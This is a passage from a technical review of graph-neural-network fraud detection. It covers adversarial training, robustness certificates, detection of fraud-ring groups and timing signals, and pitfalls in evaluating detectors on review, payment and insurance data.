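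If a fraudulent YelpChi review has one accomplice among 20 neighbours, a perfect filter would remove the 19 honest ones and leave only the accomplice. A single attack node that passed the filter would then make up half the neighbourhood. The detector would also lose the contrast between the review and its honest neighbours, which BWGNN uses as evidence of fraud.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training keeps all the links and teaches the detector to cope with attacks on them. Its objective is

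$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{G' \in \mathcal{B}(G, \Delta)} \; L\left(f_\theta(G'),\, y\right)$$

The set $\mathcal{B}(G, \Delta)$ contains every graph an attacker can make from *G* with at most Δ changes. The inner step searches this set for the graph on which the detector *f* makes the largest error *L*, given the true labels *y*. The outer step adjusts the detector's weights θ to reduce that error. In practice, training alternates between attacking the current detector and updating its weights on the attacked graph. It can't try every possible graph, so the result depends on how good the attack is.

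Mujkanovic and colleagues did not test adversarial training. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to payment networks, in which each payment is a separate link between two accounts. The attack used in the paper redirects payments to new receivers and leaves the senders and amounts unchanged. For every payment, it learns a probability of redirection and a probability for each possible new receiver. The redirection probabilities can sum to at most a set limit, Δ. The attack then samples several altered networks from these probabilities and keeps the one that harms the detector most. To save memory on large networks, it works on a limited block of payments and receivers at a time.

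The first test used artificial networks of 8,192 accounts and about 49,000 payments. The detector had to find accounts in 11 patterns, several of which resemble money-laundering schemes, such as payments that travel in a circle. An undefended detector's AUPRC fell from 99 on clean data to 80 after the attacker redirected 10% of the payments. Adversarially trained detectors scored about 88 under the same attack and stayed near 99 on clean data. Training against attacks on 0.5% of the payments gave most of the benefit.

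Some of that drop may not come from fooling the detector. If redirecting a payment breaks the only circle an account belongs to, the pattern no longer exists, but the objective still uses the original label as the correct answer.

### The penalty for disturbing short cycles

A bank might notice an attack that changed the network's overall structure. Heijmans and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the attacker's objective for changing the number of two-payment cycles (A pays B, and B pays A) and three-payment cycles (A pays B, B pays C, and C pays A):

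$$L_{\text{cycle}} = \frac{1}{2n} \sum_{c=2}^{3} \left(\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\phi(A)^c) - \mathrm{Tr}(\phi(A')^c)}{c}\right)^2$$

The matrix *A* records how many payments each account makes to each other account, *A′* is the same matrix after the attack, and *n* is the number of accounts. The function φ counts repeated payments between the same two accounts roughly as one. The trace, Tr, counts routes of *c* payments that return to their starting account. Dividing by *c* avoids counting the same cycle once for each account in it.

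If an attack reduces the number of two-payment cycles from 100 to 90 and of three-payment cycles from 300 to 280, the squared changes sum to 10² + 20² = 500. The penalty depends only on the totals, so an attacker can break a cycle in one place and create another of the same length elsewhere without increasing the penalty.

With a small weight of 0.05, the penalty greatly reduced the change in cycle counts and weakened the attack by less than one point of AUPRC. It makes the attack harder to notice but does not help protect the detector. When the team removed it from both training and testing, the trained detectors still scored 88.1 to 88.9 under attack, compared with 79.5 for the undefended detector.

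### Launderers who redirect their own payments

The second test used simulated bank data from IBM. The two main datasets have about five million and seven million payments, of which at most 0.1% are illicit. The attacker could redirect only illicit payments, and only to other accounts involved in laundering. In one test set, the attacker had 1,611 payments to redirect and 6,357 accounts to choose from.

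Redirecting half of the illicit payments reduced the detector's AUPRC by up to a fifth, while redirecting 5% or fewer reduced it by less than 5%. After training against attacks that redirected 20% of the illicit payments, the detector lost only about as much AUPRC under the 50% attack as an undefended detector lost under random redirection. Its AUPRC on clean data changed by at most 1.3 points.

Performance fell further when the attacker could redirect anyone's payments. An attack on 10% of all payments reduced the undefended detector's AUPRC by 39% to 70%, depending on the dataset. Adversarial training helped, but lowered AUPRC on unattacked data by 2.0 to 6.5 points. On two of the four datasets, the adversarially trained detector did worse than the undefended one when the attacker redirected 2% of payments or fewer. Training against an attack that no launderer could carry out can therefore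 weaken a detector for little gain.

These tests involve coordinated targets because one attacker plans all the redirections together, although that attacker controls every laundering account in the data. The attack is also adaptive because it uses the trained detector's weights. However, the same attack program supplies both the training examples and the final test, so a different attack might do more damage. The attacker also can't open new accounts or change the amounts.

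All of this evidence comes from money-laundering data and artificial payment patterns, and no one has tested whether it transfers to insurance claims or reviews. Links form differently in these settings, since a launderer can choose the receiver of each payment, while a new review gains hundreds of links at once. The closest evidence on reviews is discouraging. When Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim attacked R-GCN on YelpChi, it did worse than a graph-free network even with adversarial training.

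Adversarial training can also prepare a detector for altered features. Komarov (2026), in *Graph—Transformer Fraud Detection with Self-Supervised Pretraining and Conformal Risk Control*, used it on a graph of 1.1 million company payments with 42 planted fraud rings. When an attack changed the features twice as much as in training, the detector was 89.2% accurate, compared with 76.4% for the next-best model. But both figures are below the 95.2% accuracy that labelling every payment honest would achieve if the test set contains the same 4.8% of fraud as the full dataset.

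The comparison also does not isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the two detectors differ in other ways. It is also unclear whether the training lowers clean accuracy, because Komarov writes that it fell by 0.8 points but the published results show an increase of 0.8. The attack changed features but not links, so it did not test the detector against rings that coordinate their links.

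### Certificates from interval bounds

*Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) points out that most defences for GNNs come with no guarantee. A certificate provides one by proving that no attack within a given budget can change a node's label.

One way to obtain a certificate is to calculate the range of scores an attacker could produce. Suppose a fraudulent review scores 0.8 and has five neighbours: four accomplices that score 0.9 and an honest one that scores 0.1. The attacker can remove links or add neighbours with any score from 0 to 1. The attacker's best use of three changes is to add three neighbours that score 0, which lowers the neighbourhood average to 3.7 / 8 = 0.46. The combined score is then at least (0.8 + 0.46) / 2 = 0.63, so the review is certified as fraudulent against any three changes. With four changes, the attacker can remove all the accomplices, which lowers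 the average to 0.1 and the combined score to 0.45.

In a GNN with several layers, the neighbours' scores are uncertain too, so the ranges widen with each layer and may become too wide to prove anything. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (2025) shows how accounting for the attacker's budget can narrow them. If an attacker can remove any two of a node's five neighbours, a calculation that allows all five to disappear gives wider ranges than necessary.

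*Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) combines such ranges with an exact search for attacks. Its program, GNNev, starts with the exact calculations of the last layer and uses ranges for the earlier ones. If no values within those ranges can change the label, the node is safe. Otherwise, the program adds the exact calculations of the previous layer and tries again. If it still finds a solution after adding every layer, that solution is a working attack.

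Three-layer GNNs were tested on 1,000 random nodes each from the Amazon and Yelp fraud graphs, using one relation from each graph. Changing a small number of links was usually enough to alter a node's label. GNNs that averaged over neighbours were generally more vulnerable than those that used a sum or maximum. Changing just one feature, username length, to a value between 1 and 10 also altered the labels of 29.1% of the Amazon nodes.

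GNNev checks one target at a time and considers only links between existing nodes. A certificate of robustness against a fraud ring must also cover new accounts, reviews or claims that the ring could add.

### Randomised smoothing and added nodes

Randomised smoothing runs a detector on many random, thinned-out copies of the graph and takes a majority vote. Lai, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks*, delete each link with probability $p_e$ and each node with probability $p_n$. For a two-layer GNN, the share of copies in which any attack node can influence target *v* is at most

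$$P_v = 1 - (1-q)^{a}\,(1-q^2)^{b}, \qquad q = (1-p_e)(1-p_n)$$

Here *a* is the number of direct links from attack nodes to the target, and *b* is the number of two-link paths. In the worst case, every affected copy switches its vote from the leading label to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by twice $P_v$. The label is therefore safe if $P_v$ is less than half the gap.

Suppose $p_e$ is 0.9 and $p_n$ is 0.8, so *q* is 0.02. If 80% of the copies label a claim fraudulent and 20% label it honest, the limit is 0.3. If we ignore two-link paths, the certificate covers at most 17 direct links from attack nodes, because 1 − 0.98¹⁷ ≈ 0.29 is below the limit and 1 − 0.98¹⁸ ≈ 0.305 is above it.

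An ordinary certificate assumes the attacker can use the whole budget against each target separately. Lai and colleagues also produced a collective certificate, which accounts for the attacker having to use the same altered graph against all the targets. It calculates the largest number of targets whose labels the attack could put at risk, using an approximation that can only overstate that number. The table shows the percentage of 100 random, correctly labelled papers that each method certified with the smoothing from the example. Each attack node could have six links on Cora-ML and four on Citeseer.

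| Attack nodes | Cora-ML, one at a time | Cora-ML, collective | Citeseer, one at a time | Citeseer, collective |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 100 | 95.0 | 100 | 97.0 |
| 50 | 0 | 89.4 | 0 | 93.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 80.0 | 0 | 86.2 |
| 140 | 0 | 72.6 | 0 | 81.2 |

The collective figures are less reassuring against a small ring. With 50 attack nodes on Cora-ML, about 11 of the 100 targets have no guarantee. A ring with only five targets could concentrate on them, and all five might be among those without a guarantee. With 20 attack nodes, the ordinary certificate protects every target even if the attacker concentrates on one.

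MonTi's budget on LifeIns, 19 claims with about seven links each, is close to that last case. Its budget on YelpChi is far larger. If all 25 attack reviews link to one target and the ring spends its other 2,095 links on the target's neighbours, $P_v$ is 0.74. No label can be safe when $P_v$ is above 0.5, because the gap between the votes can't exceed 1.

The guarantee also reduces accuracy. With this smoothing, a direct link has an effect in only 2% of the copies. Lai and colleagues rejected settings that made the GNN less accurate than a graph-free network, but a setting could pass that test and still lose most of the links' benefit.

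### Voting over fixed parts of the graph

*AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) limits the effect of an attack node no matter how many links it has. It assigns each node to one of *T* subgraphs using a hash function, which turns the node's identifier into a seemingly random number. Every subgraph contains all the nodes, but each node sends messages only in its assigned subgraph. The detector labels the target in each subgraph and takes the most common label.

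An attack node can thus change at most one vote on each target. If the leading label has $c_1$ votes and the runner-up has $c_2$, the result is safe against *m* added nodes when

$$m \le \frac{c_1 - c_2 - 1}{2}$$

where the 1 guards against a tie. Suppose 56 of 60 subgraphs label a review fraudulent. A ring that adds 25 reviews, the average for MonTi on YelpChi, can reduce the majority only to 31 against 29. This holds for every target with the same margin at once, so sharing attack nodes between targets does not help the ring break the guarantee. It also holds for adaptive attacks, because the proof allows the attacker to know everything about the detector.

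In experiments on graphs of papers and products, up to about 70% of test nodes had a correct label that no attack of 200 changes (added nodes or altered links) could alter. With a graph convolutional network, accuracy without an attack fell from 73% to 68% on Cora-ML and from 81% to 76% on a graph of Amazon products, but rose from 66% to 67% on Citeseer. Labelling the Amazon test nodes took 36 seconds instead of 0.08, compared with more than four hours for an earlier smoothing method.

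Li and Wang designed this certificate for evasion attacks and warn that it may be weaker if the training data are already corrupt. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) extends the voting approach to poisoning, and its method tolerates up to 25 changed nodes or links when classifying nodes. That would cover the attack nodes of one average YelpChi ring, but a company's training data may contain nodes from many rings. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) offers guarantees against false labels and altered links in the training data, but not against added nodes.

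### Why a guarantee can hide a ring

These studies report no tests on fraud data for any of the certificates that cover added nodes. On such data, the voting method also has the drawback of limiting the influence of accomplices as strictly as that of attack nodes.

In the earlier example, an ordinary GNN flags the well-written review only because of its four accomplices. With 60 subgraphs, those accomplices can affect at most four votes. In the other 56, the detector has only the review's own features and perhaps its honest neighbour, so it labels the review honest by a large majority.

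Using fewer subgraphs gives accomplices more influence but weakens the guarantee. With five subgraphs, accomplices spread over three of them could win the vote, but no label would be guaranteed to withstand more than two added nodes. The problem is also serious in sparse graphs. A claim in LifeIns has about 15 neighbours, so with 60 subgraphs it would have none in about 78% of them.

The guarantee also does not cover changes to the target's own features, because every subgraph contains them. A ring could still rewrite its fake reviews, and a detector that relies less on links would depend more on their text.

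## Detecting the ring as a group and spotting its new accounts

A ring whose accounts each look ordinary can still be detected if they act together. For example, twenty accounts with ordinary histories become suspicious if they all review the same five products in one week. Some detectors search for groups that act together, and others search for accounts that a ring has recently added. Group detection matters most against large rings, because the MonTi attack hid members of large rings more often than members of small ones.

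### Groups of reviewers

Early group detectors often used frequent itemset mining, which finds sets of reviewers who have all reviewed the same several products. A second step ranks these groups by how suspicious they are. According to *Spotting Collective Behaviour of Online Frauds in Customer Reviews* (2019), many earlier studies improved the ranking but neglected how the groups were found. The paper's program, DeFrauder, addresses both steps. The paper also describes four reviewers who paraphrased one another's reviews to avoid detection.

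A ring can evade a rule about shared products by spreading its reviews over more accounts. Suppose the rule flags accounts that reviewed at least three of the same products. If four accounts each review the same five products, every product gets four reviews, and the rule flags all four accounts. The ring can instead add six accounts and have each of the ten review a different pair of those products. Every product still gets four reviews, but no two accounts share more than one product.

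A ring can also pad its group with honest members. *Spatio-Temporal Graph Representation Learning for Fraudster Group Detection* (2022) points out that genuine reviewers can end up in a fraudulent group, and that reviewers with similar interests form honest groups of their own. Padding can hide a ring if a group's score is the average of its members' scores. For example, if four accomplices score 0.9 each and a fifth, whose review is well written, scores 0.3, the average is 0.78. Adding five honest members who score 0.1 each lowers it to 0.44, below a cutoff of 0.5. Summing the scores would prevent this, because the total rises from 3.9 to 4.4. But 45 honest reviewers who score 0.1 each have a total of 4.5, so the detector would also flag large honest groups.

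*Detecting Fake Reviewer Groups in Dynamic Networks* (2026) criticises older methods for relying on hand-set thresholds and on a single snapshot of the graph. Its detector learns from coordination over time, which makes the result less sensitive to any one threshold. That should make splitting harder to plan, since a ring that knows a fixed rule such as "three shared products" can work out exactly how much overlap will escape detection.

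### Fake clicks on Taobao

Some sellers on Taobao hire groups to click on a popular product and a poor one in the same session, so that the site recommends the poor product to people who view the popular one. *Group-based Fraud Detection Network on e-Commerce Platforms* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a detector for this scheme and for groups that post fake ratings. The detector uses a graph that links a customer to a product for each click or rating.

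The detector, GFDN, first measures how deeply each node sits in the dense parts of the graph. An (α, β)-core is the largest part of the graph in which every customer has at least α links and every product has at least β. GFDN finds these cores for a range of values and records, for each node, which of them it belongs to. It adds this list to the customer's other features, compresses the result and sorts the customers into clusters. The probability that customer *i* belongs to cluster *j* is

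$$q_{ij} = \frac{\left(1 + \lVert x_i - c_j \rVert^2/\omega\right)^{-(\omega+1)/2}}{\sum_{k} \left(1 + \lVert x_i - c_k \rVert^2/\omega\right)^{-(\omega+1)/2}}$$

where $x_i$ is the customer's compressed description, $c_j$ is the centre of the cluster and ω controls how quickly the probability falls with distance. If ω is 1 and a customer is at distance 1 from one centre and 3 from another, the probabilities are 0.83 and 0.17. Training then makes the clusters more distinct by pushing the larger probability up, in this case towards 0.96 if the clusters are equally large.

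GFDN uses the clusters as evidence, but its final scores are for individual clicks or users. In tests on data from Taobao and Bitcoin trading, it improved F1 over the best earlier methods by at least 13.8% for fake clicks and 3.1% for fake ratings.

Padding with extra clicks does little to hide a ring from the cores, because adding links never removes a node from a core. It can only make the ring's accounts resemble very active customers. Splitting the clicks among more accounts works better. Twenty accounts that click on the same five products all belong to the (5, 20)-core. If the ring instead spreads those 100 clicks over 100 accounts, the accounts belong only to cores with α = 1, as does an honest customer who clicks once on a popular product. But the click scheme limits this tactic, because an account associates two products only if it clicks on both. A ring may escape the clusters more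 easily, since it could give its accounts different shopping histories.

### Suspicious customers at the same merchant

*Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (He and Loh, 2026) forms groups more simply, treating all the customers of one merchant or driver as a group. He and Loh, who work at the ride-hailing and delivery company Grab, argue that a ring cannot combine large scale, low cost and payouts spread over many recipients. Fake accounts, scripts and devices get cheaper in bulk, but each new merchant account or bank card needs its own identity check, and the ring must recruit each person who receives money for it. A profitable ring therefore tends to send many accounts to a few merchants.

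The method starts with a weak signal, such as a phone with its security restrictions removed. Many honest customers have such phones, but a merchant whose customers nearly all have them is suspicious. The program calculates the share of each merchant's customers who carry the signal, adjusts the shares of merchants with little data towards the average, and measures how far each share is from normal. The standard formula for such a comparison is

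$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the merchant's share, $p_0$ is the share across the platform and *n* is the merchant's number of customers.

Suppose 5% of ordinary customers carry the signal, and a merchant has 900 ordinary customers and 100 ring accounts that all carry it. Then 14.5% of the merchant's customers carry the signal, and *z* is 13.8. If the ring spreads its accounts evenly over ten merchants, each with 990 ordinary customers, the share at each falls to 5.95% and *z* to 1.4. Padding a single merchant with ordinary customers also helps the ring. With 9,900 of them, the 100 ring accounts produce a *z* of 4.4.

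He and Loh tested the method on records of two real fraud incidents, without using fraud labels to train it. In a case of promotion abuse, the signal alone had a precision of 16%. With a threshold of *z* = 10, precision rose above 91% and recall above 99%. In a case of credit card fraud, only 55.9% of known fraudsters carried the signal, but the method flagged all of those who did. Police records confirmed 17% of the flagged accounts as fraudulent. After checking unlabelled accounts by hand, He and Loh estimated that at least 87% were fraudulent.

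These are strong results for a simple method, but the fraudsters in both cases did not know about it. He and Loh argue that the platform could publish the method safely, because spreading the payouts would cost the ring too much. They acknowledge that this argument is weaker where fraudsters can cash out through loosely regulated cryptocurrency services or automated resale of digital goods. In insurance, a doctor or garage could take the place of the merchant, but this would need testing.

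Some groups have no fake accounts to find because their members are ordinary customers. *PromoGuardian* (2025) studied such groups on Meituan, a Chinese e-commerce platform, where they abuse promotions by stocking up on discounted goods or exploiting cashback offers through legitimate transactions. Its detector merges links based on place and time into one graph and applies a GNN. These groups don't need to add honest customers to disguise themselves, because their members already have genuine histories.

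### Checking whether an account fits its neighbourhood

Other detectors search for the nodes a ring has added. Bayram and Cordy (2026) observe in *Feature-Context Consistency* that an established account's features tend to match its neighbours' in predictable ways, because they have interacted repeatedly. A new attack node lacks this history. Their detector, CB-RBM, learns what a normal match looks like from accounts that nobody has reported for some time, so it needs no fraud labels.

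CB-RBM averages the features of a node's neighbours and reverses the sign of any feature on which neighbours usually differ. It then calculates how much this average helps to explain the node's own features:

$$\mathrm{CB} = \sum_{j} \left[\log\left(1 + e^{f_j + g_j}\right) - \log\left(1 + e^{f_j}\right)\right]$$

Each *j* is one of the model's hidden units, which respond to patterns in the data. The number $f_j$ is the unit's response to the node's own features, and $g_j$ is its response to the neighbourhood. If $f_j$ is 1 and $g_j$ is 2, the unit adds 1.74 to the score. If the neighbourhood is unfamiliar and $g_j$ is near 0, the unit adds almost nothing. CB-RBM flags nodes that score below a threshold, which it sets so that about 5% of honest nodes are flagged.

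Bayram and Cordy tested the detector mainly on 153,477 Ethereum wallets, some belonging to phishing scams, and 10,984 Reddit users, some banned by the site. They also used the Tolokers graph of crowd workers and YelpChi. The table shows the percentage of attack nodes detected. The last column shows results for GraphSAGE, a GNN trained on fraud labels. The Ethereum figure for decoys comes from a separate run.

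| Attack node | Ethereum | Reddit | Tolokers | YelpChi | YelpChi, GraphSAGE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fraudulent features, random neighbourhood | 100 | 97.2 | 89.3 | 34.5 | 93.3 |
| Honest features, random neighbourhood | 100 | 98.2 | 87.8 | 41.5 | 62.7 |
| Fraudulent features, 50 decoy neighbours | 100 | 100 | 96.7 | 15.0 | 94.2 |
| Fraudulent features, links to 10 well-connected honest nodes | 96.8 | 88.2 | 79.0 | 86.5 | 83.8 |

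On the two main datasets, the detector did best when the attack node had no honest neighbours. The results for attack nodes linked to well-connected honest accounts are less certain than they appear in the table. When Bayram and Cordy retrained the model on slightly fewer honest nodes for another experiment, it caught only 80.5% of these attack nodes on Ethereum and 65.5% on Reddit. Adding fraud to the training data until it made up 10% reduced the Ethereum figure to 39.0% but left the Reddit figure almost unchanged.

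Only one of the four graphs, YelpChi, covers reviews, and none covers insurance. Bayram and Cordy used only YelpChi's links between reviews of the same product in the same month. In that graph, fraudulent reviews match their neighbours slightly better than honest reviews do, perhaps because a ring posts many similar reviews together. CB-RBM is meant to detect nodes that are inconsistent with their neighbours, but a ring's coordination can make its reviews consistent with theirs.

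CB-RBM also works less well on established fraudsters. When it scored them in their own neighbourhoods, its AUC was 0.84 for real phishing wallets on Ethereum and 0.54, close to guessing, for banned users on Reddit. It almost always missed nodes with honest features and an honest neighbourhood. This is a concern because attacks such as MonTi can work even with copied features, though Bayram and Cordy did not test CB-RBM against MonTi.

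A 5% false-alarm rate can also create a lot of work, since on the Ethereum graph it means about 7,600 false alarms, compared with 1,127 phishing wallets in total. Bayram and Cordy recommend using the score to rank cases for human review instead of blocking accounts automatically, because new honest accounts may also lack a familiar neighbourhood. An insurer's new customers would have the same problem.

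The false-alarm rate stayed fairly stable as behaviour changed. After 20 simulated rounds, it was 5.2% on Ethereum and 8.4% on Reddit, while the same type of model without neighbourhood information flagged at least 89% of honest nodes. Simulating growth in the graph as well, by adding 10% more links, raised the rate to nearly 13% on both graphs, but resetting the threshold without labels brought it back to 5%.

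CB-RBM can also filter another detector's alarms. On YelpChi, it removed 88% to 94% of the false alarms that simulated change caused in seven other detectors. A company could use CB-RBM as a filter even where it is too weak to find attack nodes by itself, but the company would need to check how many correct alarms it also removed.

### Timing

Accounts that look normal individually may still post in bursts. *TH-GNN* describes a detector that combines the timing of reviews with their text and the graph. Its graph has separate nodes for users, reviews and products, and every link has a timestamp. The GNN weights each neighbour partly by the time between events.

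A second network takes as input the time gaps between each user's reviews, with each gap converted to the natural logarithm of one plus its length in seconds. A gap of one minute becomes 4.1 and a gap of one week becomes 13.3, so the network can compare very short and very long gaps on one scale.

The experiments added fake accounts to data from MovieLens, Amazon books, Amazon clothing and Yelp. In the hardest attack, language-model agents invented a persona for each account, wrote 10 to 20 plausible reviews of other products and gave the promoted product the highest rating. The detector had an average F1 of 0.825 against these agents, compared with 0.716 for SemanticShield, which uses only text.

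Removing the timing information had the largest effect of the changes tested. Across all five types of attack, with fake accounts equal to 1% of real ones, it gave these results:

| Version of the detector | F1 | False-alarm rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full detector | 0.872 | 4.1% |
| Without text | 0.839 | 5.7% |
| One simple GNN for all types of node and link | 0.830 | 6.1% |
| Without timing | 0.821 | 6.5% |

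These figures probably overstate performance on a real platform. Against the language-model agents, the detector caught about 83% of the fake accounts and wrongly flagged 4.4% of the real ones. At the lowest rate tested, five fake accounts for every 1,000 real ones, it would raise about four correct alarms and 44 false ones, for an F1 of about 0.16. The published rates produce an F1 of 0.825 only if about a fifth of the test accounts were fake. SemanticShield also scored 0.714 on MovieLens, which contains no review text, although *TH-GNN* states that SemanticShield does no better than chance on such data. The advantage of timing therefore needs confirmation in another study.

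The experiments also did not include a ring that adapts its timing, for example by posting more slowly or copying the gaps between real customers' reviews. Results from the version without timing may underestimate the damage, because a detector that has learned to rely on timing may do worse when the ring fakes it than one that never used it. Slowing down does have drawbacks for the ring. He and Loh point out that fraudsters hurry because the platform may freeze their money, and the drug resellers studied by Zhou and colleagues also need to gather their stock quickly.

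### Identity checks and shared data

A company can also make it harder for a ring to coordinate. He and Loh's argument suggests that identity checks do more good where money leaves the platform than where accounts open, because rings can acquire accounts in bulk. They cite earlier research on spam, which found that a handful of banks processed most purchases from spam advertisements and were much harder to replace than websites. That finding supports their view of where the bottleneck is, but the research did not measure the effect of a new identity check. Like hardening a relation, an identity check helps only if it blocks the ring's easiest route.

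Device checks need similar care. In the promotion abuse case, a platform that blocked everyone with the weak signal would have blocked about five honest customers for each fraudster. Families share devices, and some honest customers modify their phones. Counting such signals by merchant was much more reliable than using them to judge individual accounts.

A ring can also split its claims among several insurers, which data sharing addresses. Suppose a ring submits 20 claims through one doctor, five to each of four insurers. Each insurer can link its five claims in 10 pairs, which makes 40 pairs across the four. If the insurers pool their records, they can link all 20 claims in 190 pairs. The South African funeral claims had the same structure.

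British insurers also share intelligence through the Insurance Fraud Bureau. Its director describes an expansion of its partnerships and intelligence-sharing in *IFB on connecting dots to disrupt insurance fraud* (Jallow, 2026). The evidence that sharing works comes mainly from individual cases. A better test would compare how much ring fraud the same insurers detect with and without pooled data.

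### Investigators

A list of suspicious groups still leaves someone to decide which are innocent. FraudAuditor, the system that Zhou and colleagues built for Chinese health insurance, combines automatic grouping with expert review. It first gives every pair of visits by different patients to the same institution a weight:

$$w = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{\max(10,\, |t_i - t_j|)} & \text{if } |t_i - t_j| \le 60 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

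The times are in minutes, and auditors can extend the limit from one hour to up to 24 hours. FraudAuditor adds up the weights for each pair of patients, ignoring pairs with fewer than four joint visits unless the auditor changes that minimum. Louvain, a standard algorithm, then finds groups whose members have unusually strong links to one another.

If two patients make five joint visits and arrive one minute apart each time, their link is 5/10 = 0.5. The link falls to 0.1 if they arrive 50 minutes apart and disappears if they arrive more than an hour apart. An auditor can respond by extending the one-hour limit, but this also links more honest patients.

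Zhou and colleagues tried the system on 1,035 patients from one district, with more than 46,000 visits in 2019 and 2020. One auditor limited the search to drugstores and community hospitals and found 48 groups. He narrowed these to groups with visits less than a minute apart, then examined two closely connected groups and four patients linked to them. The patients had dissimilar diagnoses but bought similar drugs. Two of them had no medical records from January to November 2019, then made their first visit together in December. A later investigation confirmed that the group bought drugs to resell and worked with salespeople, and that the drugstore gained sales.

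In the second case, another auditor cleared a group that the system had ranked second, with 140 joint visits. Three of its patients had similar long-term conditions and bought drugs for those conditions. They went to the same community hospital about once a week and spent about the same amount each time. She concluded that they probably knew each other and marked the group as normal, though no separate investigation confirmed this.

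In these cases, experts added to the group score by checking records. Both groups made frequent visits together, and the auditors told them apart by comparing diagnoses, drugs and histories. Adding accounts can change a ring's neighbourhood average but not these records, though the ring could prepare more convincing ones for future claims.

Six experts who worked with the team but had not helped design the system rated its main features 4 to 4.5 out of 5. One said it could greatly shorten manual analysis, and another said it took time to learn. Zhou and colleagues did not measure the time saved, the number of rings missed or the share of groups that auditors judged correctly.

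## How to test a detector against rings

On YelpChi, trees with neighbourhood averages have an AUC of 0.960 without an attack. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim lowered it to 0.659 with the best of their earlier attack programs, and to 0.442 after adding a more thorough one. The detector, the data and the attacker's budget were the same both times. A robustness figure therefore depends on the attack used in the test as well as the detector. It can also depend on the labels, the data split and the performance measure.

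### What the labels record

A tester can only use frauds that someone has already found, so a ring that nobody noticed counts as honest. YelpChi's labels come from Yelp's own filter, so a high AUC there means that a detector mostly agrees with the filter. The Amazon labels come from "helpful" votes, and an insurer's labels come from past investigations.

*Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph* (2025) calls this problem hidden fraud. The labelling errors are mainly missed fraud, and the chance of an error depends on both the node and its neighbours. That fits how investigators find rings. After catching one member, they often check the others, while a ring with no known member stays entirely unlabelled.

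Hidden fraud can make the worse of two detectors look better. Suppose a test set contains 20 known fraudulent claims and 20 that nobody has found. One detector flags all 40 and nothing else. Its true precision is 100%, but only 50% when measured against the labels. Another detector copies the insurer's old rules and flags the 20 known claims and five honest ones, for a precision of 80%. The second detector scores higher on the test even though it misses half the fraud.

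The monthly expert checks that Liang and colleagues report avoid part of this problem. If experts check 300 flagged accounts and find 80% precision, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points. But checking flagged accounts can't reveal the rings that the detector missed, so experts must also check unflagged accounts, as Hooi and colleagues did for FRAUDAR on Twitter. If 1% of unflagged accounts are fraudulent, 300 checks will find only about three, so a useful estimate needs a much larger sample.

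Labels also limit which rings an experiment can include. Every target in the tests by Choi and colleagues was a known fraud, so a filter, a fact-checker or an investigator had already caught it. Rings that have never been caught may behave differently.

### Leakage between training and test data

Leakage occurs when a detector learns from information it would not have in real use. *ST-GAT* (2026), a study of network intrusion, cites a survey of 17 scientific fields by Kapoor and Narayanan, who showed that leakage can reverse conclusions about which model is best. Even routine preparation can cause it, such as rescaling the features using the whole dataset before splitting it.

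A random split lets a detector train on claims from December and then score earlier claims from June. *Towards Quantum-Ready Blockchain Fraud Detection via Ensemble Graph Neural Networks* (2025) recommends running both random and chronological splits, because the gap between their results indicates how much a model relies on patterns that do not last.

Maganti (2026), in *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability*, measured a related effect on Elliptic, a graph of Bitcoin payments. Maganti trained detectors on the first 34 time steps and tested them on the last 15. GraphSAGE had an F1 of 0.689 when the test period's nodes and links were absent during training, and 0.294 when they were present. Tang and colleagues found the reverse on the same graph, where BWGNN did much better when test nodes were visible during training. The two studies used different models and measures, but together they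 suggest that including test nodes in the training graph can distort results in either direction.

A random forest without a GNN did best in Maganti's tests, with an F1 of 0.821, but it still used graph information because 71 of the dataset's features summarise neighbouring transactions. Insurers could easily mistake such a model for a graph-free one. A column such as "other claims through this doctor" is information from the graph, and a ring can change it by filing more claims. A plain neural network without links scored only 0.549, so the choice of learner also matters.

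Maganti also criticises earlier studies for reporting a single score for the whole test period. This overall average hides the fact that detection almost collapsed late in the period, when the share of fraud fell from 11.6% to 0.3%.

*Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard* (2026) points out that a benchmark may feed test labels back to a model before they would be available. This matters for GAGA and BiRank, which use the labels of a node's neighbours. If a claim arrives in March and investigators confirm an accomplice's fraud in June, a fair test must hide the accomplice's label when the detector scores the March claim.

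Splitting a dataset by node can also put members of the same ring in both the training and test sets. Choi and colleagues divided the nodes into training, validation and test sets before forming rings from the fraudulent nodes within each set. If a ring posted ten reviews and a random split put 40% of nodes in training and 40% in testing, about four of its reviews would fall in each. The chance that none would fall in training is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. Such a test measures how well a detector finds the rest of a known ring, which is easier than finding a new one. The overlap may also help the attacker, because MonTi trains on rings from the training set. Nobody appears to have measured how much the overlap affects results by splitting the same fraud data both by node and by ring.

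### How many known frauds a test needs

Known frauds are scarce, so chance can decide which detector wins. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim derived a guarantee for a tester who picks the best of *K* detectors by their AUC under attack on a validation set. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen detector's true AUC under those attacks is no more than 2ε below that of the best candidate, where

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_+} + \frac{1}{n_-}\right)\ln\frac{2K}{\delta}}$$

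and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of fraudulent and honest nodes in the validation set. With three detectors, 95% confidence, 100 frauds and 10,000 honest claims, 2ε is 0.31, which is too wide to be useful. Ten times as much data reduces it to 0.10.

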